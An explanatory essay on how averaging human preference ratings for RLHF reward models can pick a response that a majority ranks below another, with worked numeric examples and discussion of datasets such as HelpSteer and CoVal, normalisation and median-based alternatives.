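# Condorcet violations in score-based aggregation of human preference ratings

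## Ratings, comparisons and the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet violation occurs when one option would win a majority vote against each of the others, taken one at a time, but the voting rule picks a different option. Voting theorists have known about this problem since the eighteenth century. It matters for AI because developers ask many people to judge a system's answers and pool the judgments into one score per answer. The answer with the best score can be one that most of those people rank below another answer.

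A *rater* is a person who judges the options, called a voter in voting theory and an annotator in machine learning. A *response* is one of those options, usually an AI system's answer to a prompt, and corresponds to a candidate in an election.

### From human judgments to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses pooled human judgments to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any response a single number. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

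Raters can judge responses in several formats. A *rating* is a number for one response on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two responses is better. Raters can also rank a longer list, which developers usually split into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, and Lambert notes that even when raters mark how much better one response is, developers have often kept only which response won.

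Ratings are reduced in the same way. For Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators rated two responses to each prompt. The developers turned every unequal pair of ratings into a comparison, dropped the ties, and used the comparisons to train both the language model and its reward model. If a comparison records only which response was rated higher, ratings of 9 and 1 produce the same record as ratings of 7 and 6.

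For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the responses by choosing among six verdicts, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid. The verdicts correlated closely with the differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale is too coarse to register many preferences.

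The more recent *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used far more raters per item. It took 50 prompts with no single right answer and collected 25 ratings for each of 15 responses per prompt, along with 25 comparisons for each of 10 response pairs per prompt. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their verdicts were spread almost evenly over the available options. Few other datasets show the spread of opinion on a single response so fully. But 15 responses make 105 possible pairs, and 10 pairs are far too few to determine how every response would fare against every other in a majority vote.

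Once the reward model exists, small differences in its numbers can have large effects. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the usual training objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model under training, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from. The KL term measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty on that difference. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(\beta r)$ and rescales. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring one ends up about 1.2 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and more than seven times as likely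 at $\beta = 10$. A pooling rule that scores the wrong response slightly higher can therefore change much of the trained model's output.

### Majority contests

Voting theory starts from a *profile*, which lists every rater's preferences over all the responses. The notation $y \succ_i y'$ means that rater $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$. With $n$ raters, $y$ beats $y'$ by *pairwise majority* when more than $n/2$ of them prefer $y$ to $y'$, regardless of how strongly any rater feels.

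A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response by pairwise majority. A profile has at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. A *Condorcet loser* is a response that loses to every other response by pairwise majority. A profile can lack either one. Suppose one rater ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*. Every response loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

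A *score-based rule* turns each rater's judgment of each response into a number and picks the response with the best total, average or median. It always has an answer, apart from ties, because scores cannot form a cycle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. When majority preferences form a cycle, no assignment of one number per response can match all of them. A *Condorcet violation* is a narrower problem, which occurs when a Condorcet winner exists and the rule picks a different response. Cycles need separate treatment, and the rules that respect majority contests differ mainly in how they resolve cycles.

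In the eighteenth century, the French mathematicians Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to count ranked ballots. Borda wanted to give candidates points for their place on each ballot and elect the one with the highest total. Condorcet objected that this count could pass over a candidate whom a majority preferred to every rival. Their dispute matters for AI because the standard way of training reward models follows Borda's count under idealised conditions.

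Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a ballot from every voter that covers all of them. In RLHF, by contrast, each rater sees a few responses, each response reaches a few raters, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig distinguish two tasks, extending judgments to new responses and combining judgments that conflict, and argue that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on the first. A small example in which everyone rates every response involves only the second.

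### The 100-rater example

Suppose 100 raters each rate three responses from 0 to 10. The raters fall into two groups, and everyone within a group gives the same ratings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 raters | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 45 raters | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Average rating | 4.30 | 7.35 | 1.35 |

Comparing the ratings within each row gives the majority contests. The group of 55 raters prefers A to B, rating them 7 and 6, and also prefers A to C. The other 45 raters prefer both B and C to A, so A beats each of them by 55 to 45. All 100 raters prefer B to C. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, and C, which loses both its contests, is the Condorcet loser.

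The *mean-rating rule*, known in elections as range voting or score voting, picks the response with the highest average rating. A's average is (55 × 7 + 45 × 1) / 100 = 4.30, and B's is (55 × 6 + 45 × 9) / 100 = 7.35. The rule picks B by a wide margin of 3.05 points, which is a Condorcet violation. This happens because an average reflects the size of each rater's preference and a majority contest does not.

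Dai and Fleisig adapt "Condorcet consistency" to reward models, but their formal condition compares average rewards across raters, while the classical definition counts how many raters prefer each option. If the ratings in the table are the raters' rewards, Dai and Fleisig's condition requires B to score higher than A, which is the reverse of the classical requirement.

### Noise, or a difference in values

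Whether the choice of B is a mistake depends partly on why the raters disagree. They may disagree because of noise, meaning that one response is in fact better but raters make errors in reporting which one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model for comparisons, has this form. In it, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is a reward common to all raters and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference into a probability. A 55–45 split then means that A's reward is about 0.2 above B's and that every rater has the same 55% chance of choosing A. Pooling the raters' choices gives an estimate of this difference in reward, and a larger sample makes the estimate more accurate.

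The other possibility is that 55 people want A, 45 want B, and all of them would give the same answer tomorrow. More raters would then make the estimated size of each group more precise, but they wouldn't reduce the disagreement. As Halpern and colleagues point out, reward modelling in this situation is a form of preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation, and it fixes trade-offs between people's values whether or not the developers meant it to.

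A single 55–45 count could come from either a single set of rewards with common noise or two groups with different preferences, but only the two groups can produce the full set of results in the example, and they do so exactly. If A had a slightly higher common reward than B, A should beat C at least as often as B does. Yet B beats C by 100 to 0, and A beats C by only 55 to 45.

Developers can also put the same comparison to the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want AI systems to use stored personal information, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. As a rough estimate, if we ignore ties and assume that each person has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with the same probability $p$ each time, then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$,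 which gives $p = 0.8$. At that error rate, raters who all held the same preference would split about 80–20. Noise within individuals is therefore substantial and could explain much of the disagreement in preference data. A split near 55–45 would require much noisier judgments or raters with different preferences. However, the sample is small, and consistency was lower on pairs where participants had called one response only slightly better, so close calls may well be that noisy.

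People who build preference datasets often assume that disagreement between annotators is noise. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three ratings were more than two points apart, reasoning that nobody could confidently estimate the "ground-truth preference". They also dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, on a measure that corrects for chance, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878.

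Together, these filters kept only pairs on which the retained annotators all preferred the same response. Three verdicts within two points of each other can favour different responses only if they are a mix of −1 and 1, and their average is then a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero. NVIDIA's larger successor dataset, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, used the same procedure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, explain that a large remaining disagreement suggests a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Excluding such tasks is sensible for code that either runs or doesn't, but on questions of tone or politics it removes the cases where people differ, and a reward model trained on the rest has no direct record of them.

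Other teams treat the same disagreement differently. For data on the use of software tools, Cohere took a majority vote among at least three annotators. If two annotators find the first response slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, a majority vote records a win for the first response, whereas NVIDIA's procedure discards the pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) counts each annotator's judgment as a separate vote, which preserves the split. Jiang and colleagues also want to preserve disagreement, but they use the average rating to represent the judgment that raters share. Each of these teams chose a pooling rule before any reward model is trained on the data. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, notes that the same preferences can yield different winners under different rules, so choosing a rule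 is a value judgment. Lambert still lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

What makes a rule good depends on whether disagreement among raters is noise or reflects their values. If it is noise, a developer should want the rule that most often identifies the better response. The best rule for this depends on how raters err. Averaging does well when errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, but worse when a few raters are wildly off. If disagreement reflects values, there is no hidden right answer to check the rule against, and the developer has to ask what each outcome means for the people concerned. In the 100-rater example, A is the first choice of 55 people and the last choice of 45, while B is the first choice of 45 and the second choice of the other 55. If those rankings reflect values, recruiting more raters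 would not settle which outcome is better.

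## How the highest average rating can lose to a majority

For a response $y$ with ratings $s_1(y), \dots, s_n(y)$ from $n$ raters, the mean-rating rule computes

$$\bar s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(y)$$

and picks the response with the largest result. A reward model can end up following this rule without anyone having chosen it. It happens whenever a developer fits the model to individual ratings with squared error, the usual loss function for predicting numbers.

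### Why squared error produces the average

Suppose a reward model gives some response the number $r$. Squared error charges it $(r - s_i)^2$ for each rating, and the average charge splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r - s_i)^2 = (r - \bar s)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2$$

The last term measures how much the raters disagree with each other, and no choice of $r$ changes it. The other term is zero only when $r = \bar s$, so training pushes the model towards the average rating. In the 100-rater example, 55 raters give A a 7 and 45 give it a 1. Predicting 7, the most common rating, gives a mean squared error of 16.2. Predicting the average, 4.30, gives 8.91, the lowest possible, even though no rater gave A anything close to 4.30.

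With many prompts, the model learns the expected rating of each response if it is flexible enough and has enough data, and if the raters for every response are drawn at random from the same group. If A were shown mostly to people who like it, its average would come from a different group of people than the other averages.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models in this way. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated pairs of responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and the reward model learned to predict all five ratings under squared error. A later paper by Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this approach with Bradley–Terry training on the same prompts and responses, using RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores a designated better response above a worse one. A model fitted only to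 helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, a standard Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5%, and a model fitted first to ratings and then to comparisons weighted by strength of preference scored 93.7%. Fitting ratings was therefore competitive with fitting comparisons, but RewardBench has one right answer per pair, so it can't show how either approach treats raters who disagree.

Developers also transform ratings before fitting reward models to them. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) converts each rating into a target reward and combines squared error with a classification loss, so the regression part learns the average of the targets. *Poolwise* (2026) includes reward models fitted by regression to ratings reduced to two values. If a cutoff produces the two values, the average becomes the share of ratings that meet the cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can decide the winner. In the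 100-rater example, if ratings of 6 or more count as good, B gets 100% and A gets 55%. If only ratings of 7 or more count, A still gets 55% but B drops to 45%.

Training is meant to bring a model's scores close to the average ratings, but a real model's scores may be far from them. In the *Poolwise* experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model trained on two-valued ratings correctly ordered 62.9% of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

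Filtering the ratings before training can matter even more. For HelpSteer2, three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators joined, and the dataset kept the three ratings closest to each other. When the 100-rater example is rescaled to 0–4 and rounded, the larger group rates A 3 and B 2, while the smaller group rates A 0 and B 4. Any three annotators drawn from both groups therefore differ by three points on A, which brings in the extra two. If those two rate both responses, the three closest ratings all come from whichever group has at least three of the five annotators, so A scores above B about 59% of the time. If the developers instead averaged the ratings of three random raters, A would score higher only when all three belonged to the larger group, about 17% of the time.

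In a small sample, a filter meant to remove noise can make an average behave much like a majority vote, because it discards the strong dissenting ratings that would otherwise let a minority prevail. Wang, Dong and colleagues recognised that annotators may differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, and chose their two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. The calculations below use averages without such a filter.

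### How large a majority can lose

In the 100-rater example, 55 raters each score A one point above B, for a total of 55 points. The other 45 each score B eight points above A, for a total of 360. The difference of 305 points, divided by 100 raters, gives B an average lead of 3.05 points.

In general, suppose a share $f$ of raters prefer A by $d$ points and the rest prefer B by $D$ points. Then

$$\bar s(B) - \bar s(A) = (1-f)D - fd$$

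and B wins when

$$f < \frac{D}{D+d}$$

With $D = 8$ and $d = 1$, the threshold is 8/9, or about 89%. B would still win if 88 of the 100 raters held the larger group's view, but A would win with 89. The formula also works when raters within a group differ, with $d$ and $D$ as the average leads in each group. Raters who give both responses the same rating don't affect which one wins, so $f$ is the larger group's share of those who rate the two differently.

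The condition is equivalent to $D/d > f/(1-f)$. A minority can overrule a 55–45 majority if its average lead is more than about 1.22 times the majority's. The threshold is 1.5 for a 60–40 majority and 9 for a 90–10 majority. Close majorities are therefore easy to overturn, even when nobody feels very strongly. MacIver's *Small elections comparing Majority Judgement, Range Voting and Condorcet winners* gives an example on a scale from 0 to 4 in which three of five voters prefer one candidate by one point and the other two prefer the rival by two points. The rival wins on total score, 7 to 6.

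The largest majority that can lose depends on the scale. If raters must use whole numbers and the scale has width $W$ (its top value minus its bottom value), a rater who prefers one option to another scores it between 1 and $W$ points higher. A majority that makes up more than $W/(W+1)$ of the raters therefore cannot lose.

| Scale | Width | A majority can lose if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 80% |
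| 0 to 10 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 0 to 99 | 99 | 99% |

To check the middle row, suppose 90 raters give A 6 and B 5, and 10 give A 0 and B 10. A averages 5.4 and B averages 5.5, so B wins although nine in ten raters prefer A. If one of the ten switched to the majority's ratings, A would average 5.46 and B 5.45, and A would win. If the original averages served directly as rewards and both responses started out equally likely, the 0.1 gap would be enough for training with $\beta = 10$ to make B about 2.7 times as likely as A.

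In *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, Darlington (2017) makes the same point with the 0–99 scale. If 98 voters rate A one point above B and the last voter gives A 0 and B 99, B wins by one point in total. On a scale that allows any decimal, the majority can rate A above B by an arbitrarily small margin, so any majority short of unanimity can lose.

A coarser scale protects majorities better, but only those that show up in the ratings, and it hides more preferences. If raters can only approve or disapprove, the threshold is 50% and the average can never overrule a majority that shows up in the ratings, but many preferences won't show up. FairVote's *Alternatives to RCV* describes an approval vote in which 99 of 100 voters slightly prefer the first of two candidates but approve both, while the last voter approves only the second. The second candidate wins by one vote. FairVote, an American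 group that campaigns for ranked choice voting, invented this case, but even a five-point scale left many preferences unrecorded in the HelpSteer2-Preference data. The 80% limit for a five-point scale therefore covers only the preferences that raters could express on that scale.

The mean-rating rule does always respect unanimity. If every rater rates B above C, B's average must be higher because every rater adds to B's lead. All 100 raters in the example rate B above C, so C can't win. B's average is also higher if at least one rater rates B above C and nobody rates C above B.

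Unless the raters are unanimous, the rule can even pick the Condorcet loser, the response that loses every pairwise majority contest. With only two responses, every Condorcet violation has this result because there is only one contest to lose. It can also happen with three. Suppose 60 raters give X 7, Y 6 and Z 5, and 40 raters give X 0, Y 1 and Z 10. Z loses to both X and Y by 60 to 40. The averages are 4.2 for X, 4.0 for Y and 7.0 for Z, so Z wins even though a majority ranks it last.

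### Should strength of preference count?

Whether these results are a defect depends on whether people who care more should have more influence. Supporters of averaging think they should. Hillinger (2005) calls it "utilitarian voting" and argues that nothing justifies restricting how voters score the alternatives on a given scale. Shentrup and Smith (2015) regard range voting with honest scores as utilitarianism in practice, because it picks the option with the greatest total value to the voters. On this view, the mean-rating rule picks the right option in the 100-rater example, since 55 people rate B one point lower than A and the other 45 rate it eight points higher.

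*The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting*, a web page by advocates of the method, illustrates the idea with a story it credits to Lomax. Three people have to share one pizza. Two prefer pepperoni but like mushroom almost as much. The third is Jewish and cannot eat pepperoni, and mushroom is that person's favourite. A majority vote can give them pepperoni, and hardly anyone would call that the better outcome. The story is persuasive because we know that pepperoni would leave one person without dinner. A developer who has only ratings can see that someone gave one response a 9 and another a 1, but not why.

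Darlington argues that majority rule is the only acceptable way to choose between two candidates. It gives equal weight to everyone who favours the same candidate, however strongly they feel, while both well-known rules that use rating scales can elect someone whom all but one voter rank second. If majority rule is right for every pair, he argues, then a candidate who wins every pair should win the election. This last step is sound, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a strong preference should outweigh several weak ones. They will already reject majority rule for two candidates, at least when the ratings show how strong the preferences are.

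Darlington also ran simulations in which majority rule picked the better candidate more often than a rule based on medians did, but these provide little evidence about averages. In a related example, he placed 99 voters on a left–right scale and had each rate two candidates by their distance from the voter. With honest ratings, the candidate who won the majority vote by 59 to 40 also had the higher average. His objection to averaging in that example concerns voters who exaggerate, which is a separate problem from strength of preference.

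A more fundamental objection is that points from different people may not be comparable. One person's 7 and another's 7 need not stand for the same amount of anything, and neither majority contests nor the ratings themselves reveal how to convert between them. The force of this objection depends on the numbers. Suppose a point from a rater in the majority is really worth $k$ points from a rater in the minority. B's lead disappears when

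$$k > \frac{(1-f)D}{fd}$$

In the 100-rater example, this ratio is 360/55, so B has the greater total value unless the first group's points are worth more than about 6.5 times the second group's. With the 90–10 split, the ratio is 100/90, or about 1.1, so a 12% error in converting between the groups could change the answer. A rough conversion can support choosing B in the first case but is close to useless in the second, so calling the points "not comparable" is too sweeping.

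Supporters of range voting reply that a majority can always get its way by giving its favourite the top score and everyone else the bottom one, as the Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* points out. If a majority making up a fraction $f$ of raters did this on a scale from 0 to $W$, its favourite would average at least $fW$, and no rival could average more than $(1-f)W$. If the 55 raters did this for A, A would average 5.95 and B 4.05. The Center, which promotes approval and score voting, infers that a majority that doesn't do this must be nearly indifferent, so overruling it does little harm and "may even be desirable."

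This reply does not apply well to reward models. Voters know the candidates and can use polls to guess whether they are in the majority. Annotators see two responses, follow guidelines on what a 3 or a 4 means, and usually do not know what other annotators think or how the developer will combine their ratings. An annotator who rates two responses one point apart might be nearly indifferent between them, or the guidelines might put the responses in neighbouring categories.

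There is some evidence that the gaps between ratings are informative. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that 58.0% of slight preferences went with a one-point difference in helpfulness, while 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points. But these figures combine several annotators' judgments of each response, so they don't show that four points from one annotator mean the same as four points from another. They also don't show that the annotators would gain or lose anything. Someone who rates an answer 0 for helpfulness may be reporting that it fails the user, with no personal stake in it. The utilitarian argument works only if the rating measures what is at stake for somebody.

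The organisations in this debate also campaign for competing voting systems. FairVote's principle is that a candidate who is the first choice of a majority should win. It thinks a Condorcet winner, who beats every rival head to head, sometimes shouldn't win if too few voters rank them first. Its preferred system, ranked choice voting, eliminates the candidates with the fewest first choices one by one, and can also pass over a Condorcet winner. The Center for Election Science cites the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where Bob Kiss won although voters preferred Andy Montroll to him by 54% to 46%. In the 100-rater example, A is both the first choice of a majority and the Condorcet winner, so FairVote's principle and Darlington's both select A.

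MacIver worked through four small elections and liked the range winner's result in three of them and the Condorcet winner's in two, though he was not confident about any of them. These are one person's intuitions about invented numbers, but they seem reasonable. The case for averaging looks strongest when the raters are the people affected, their ratings express how much the outcome matters to them, and the minority's lead is large enough to survive considerable error in comparing points between raters. In the 90–10 example, the lead is too small for that, even if the example meets the other two conditions.

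### CoVal and average ratings of criteria

OpenAI has used average ratings on questions where people's values differ. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt in a set chosen because the ideal behaviour might be subjective. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some of them.

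In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026, participants also rated criteria that a response might meet. For each prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. *CoVal* turned these ratings into a scoring system. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants favoured a response that gave arguments on both sides and opposed one that took a clear, one-sided stance.

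The full version of the dataset, CoVal-full, covers 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. Before scaling, the score of a response $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_j z_j(y)\, \bar w_j\, n_j^{1/4}$$

where $z_j(y)$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar w_j$ is the average rating of that criterion with its sign, and $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it. Hitzig and colleagues then divide by the highest achievable score for the prompt, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

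The threshold derived above applies to each criterion. If 55 participants rate a criterion 1 and 45 rate it −8, its average is −3.05, so a response loses points for doing what most participants wanted. At the extremes of the scale, with supporters at 1 and opponents at −10, just under 91% of participants can support a criterion that still counts against a response.

If every participant rated every criterion, the formula would be equivalent to the mean-rating rule. Each participant's ratings would imply a score for each response, and the total would order the responses by the average of those scores. But participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion has only one rating. Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root to favour widely rated criteria with diminishing returns, but the returns diminish so quickly that a lone author has a great deal of influence.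 A criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5 has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10. If the weight grew in proportion to the number of raters, the weights would be 80 and 10.

They also built a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict for each prompt. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

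To test the scores, they recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, and used 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked up to three responses per prompt: the one the original crowd had ranked highest, a rewrite that incorporated up to three of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger score differences predicted preferences more reliably, while small ones predicted them at close to chance.

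The scores agreed better with the crowd as a whole. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues combined the participants' rankings into one ranking and calculated the share of response pairs that the scores put in the same order. The share was 0.75 for CoVal-full and 0.76 for CoVal-core, or roughly 2.3 of the three pairs per prompt. On the original responses, which the same participants had seen before writing their criteria, it was 0.61 and 0.58, though the two sets of responses are too different for a direct comparison.

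However, Hitzig and colleagues also used averages to produce the crowd's order. They converted each participant's ranking into positions and averaged these across participants. In the 100-rater example, A is first for 55 people and third for 45, which gives an average position of 1.90. B's average position is 1.55 and C's is 2.55, so the order is B, A, C, the same as for average ratings. A score based on average ratings would therefore match the crowd on all three pairs, a perfect 1.0, while ranking A, the Condorcet winner, second.

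The measure based on individual choices is more informative, because on each pair it is highest when the score matches the majority preference. But the difference can be small. In the 100-rater example, the order B, A, C agrees with 66.7% of individual preferences, and the majority order A, B, C agrees with 70%. An overall figure of just over 60% is not enough to determine how many majority preferences the scores contradict.

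Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and they used it to compare five models from the GPT-5 family. They warn that treating the score as a target could encourage responses that satisfy a checklist superficially. They also say that no single way of combining the ratings is correct, and that the method chosen can favour consensus, the majority, or a few people with strong views. The original rankings, from about 17 participants per prompt, are public, so other researchers can count the majority contests.

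## Uneven use of the scale, medians and exaggerated ratings

Some raters are harsher than others, and some spread their ratings over more of the scale. Differences in spread distort an average more than differences in harshness, because they give some raters more influence than others who feel just as strongly. If one rater gives two responses 5 and 1, and another who avoids the ends of the scale gives them 3 and 4, the first rater's favourite has the higher average.

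### How much raters differ

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured these habits by having 15 specialists, five for each of three genres, judge Chinese paintings in two formats. Each specialist rated 50 paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on five aspects such as composition, then compared pairs of the same paintings after a two-day break. The specialists studied reference paintings illustrating each score before they began rating, and could consult them while they worked. Even so, their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. Because each genre had its own panel, differences between the paintings may explain part of the spread in averages, although every genre included good, middling and poor work.

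The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.795 for rankings derived from comparisons and 0.697 for those derived from ratings. Zhao and colleagues also converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. The converted ratings of all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, while their direct comparisons agreed on 42.4%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the direct comparisons.

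A likely cause of this difference is that a five-point scale forces experts to give many of the 50 paintings the same score, especially if they mostly use 1s and 5s. Harshness can't explain it, because an expert who takes a point off every painting still ranks them in the same order. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, compared with 7 for the ratings.

Zhao and colleagues cite similar findings for text. Song and colleagues (2025) found that people judging machine translations agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in each one separately. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found that ratings and rankings from the same annotators contradict each other on a substantial fraction of items. So switching between ratings and rankings may change which response wins, even with the same raters.

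### Putting raters on a common scale

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings. If every rater rates every response, this lowers all the responses' averages by the same amount, so it can't change their order. In the 100-rater example, both groups have the same average rating, 13/3 (about 4.33), so neither group is harsher.

Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings can change which response ranks higher when raters see different responses, as they usually do in RLHF. Suppose a rater whose ratings average 4 gives one response a 4, and a rater whose ratings average 2 gives another response a 3. The first response has the higher raw score, but the second ranks higher after subtraction because it is one point above its rater's average. This correction is right if the second rater is harsh, but wrong if that rater happened to see mostly bad responses.

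Differences in spread need a stronger repair. A common one stretches each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde s_i(y) = \frac{s_i(y) - \min_z s_i(z)}{\max_z s_i(z) - \min_z s_i(z)}$$

Applied to the 100-rater example, this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 raters | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 45 raters | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

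B still wins, by 0.37, which is a slightly larger share of the scale than its original lead of 3.05 points out of 10. But if the developer drops C from the list, the larger group's ratings of A and B stretch from 7 and 6 to 1 and 0, and the smaller group's from 1 and 9 to 0 and 1. A then wins with an average of 0.55 to B's 0.45. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and C could never have won, since everyone prefers B to it.

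With only two responses, stretching always produces majority rule. Each rater's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, however small the gap was, so a response's average is the share of raters who prefer it. A rater who scores both the same has no range to stretch, so the developer has to leave that rater out or give both responses the same value. Centring the scores and dividing by each rater's standard deviation instead also produces majority rule, because the scores of every rater who distinguishes between the two responses become 1 and −1. With all three responses in the example, B still wins under this method.

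With stretched ratings, as with Borda's count, the result therefore depends on which other responses are on the list. Darlington defends this dependence with an example from sport. Team X wins all nine of its games against Y, Y wins all nine against Z, and Z beats X five games to four. X has the most wins and looks like the champion. If the league suspends Y and ignores its games, Z comes out ahead of X, even though Y's games were evidence of how good X and Z are.

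The ratings of C are similarly evidence that the 55 raters consider B almost as good as A by comparison with C. For reward models, however, the comparison depends partly on chance, because a developer who samples a few responses from a language model gets a different list each time. One terrible response can push everyone's scores for the rest closer together.

Stretching also gives the gap between the best and worst response the same weight for every rater. A rater who gives three responses 5, 5 and 4 ends up with 1, 1 and 0, the same as a rater who gives them 10, 10 and 0. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but also real differences in how much they care.

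Zhao and colleagues instead take the order of the paintings mainly from the comparisons and use ratings only to set the scale. For each genre and aspect, they look for two anchor paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on which the experts' ratings differ least. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores gave the same result for 98.5% of pairs. The anchors put the paintings on a common scale, but they don't show how strongly each expert feels. Because they are the paintings on which the experts disagree least, they can't help settle whether a small group's strong objection should outweigh a large group's mild preference.

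### Medians and majority judgment

Another approach is to replace the average with the median, the middle rating when all ratings for a response are in order. In the 100-rater example, the medians are 7 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so A, the Condorcet winner, has the highest median. The smaller group could raise its rating of B from 9 to 10 without changing B's median.

A reward model learns the median if its developer trains it on absolute error, $|r - s_i|$, instead of squared error. If the model raises its prediction $r$ slightly, its error falls for every rater above $r$ and rises by the same amount for every rater below. The average error is therefore lowest when equal numbers of raters are on each side. For response A, predicting the median of 7 gives an average absolute error of 2.70, while predicting the average rating of 4.30 gives 2.97. Here, replacing squared error with absolute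 error changes the winner from B to A.

However, the median can also pass over a Condorcet winner, as this example with three raters shows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Median | 4 | 8 |

Raters 1 and 2 prefer A, but B has the higher median because a different majority (raters 1 and 3) rates B at 8 or higher and another (raters 2 and 3) rates A below 8. Each median depends on where a response's ratings fall on the scale, and only indirectly on how they compare with the other response's ratings.

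Ranking by median can even contradict a majority preference that ranking by average would follow. In an example by Darlington on a scale from 1 to 6, 49 voters rate A 2 and B 1, another 49 rate A 6 and B 5, and one rates A 3 and B 4. The last voter's ratings are the medians, so B wins by 4 to 3 although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. The averages are 3.99 for A and 3.01 for B. A's median would be higher if every voter rated A above B, so the single dissenter reverses the result.

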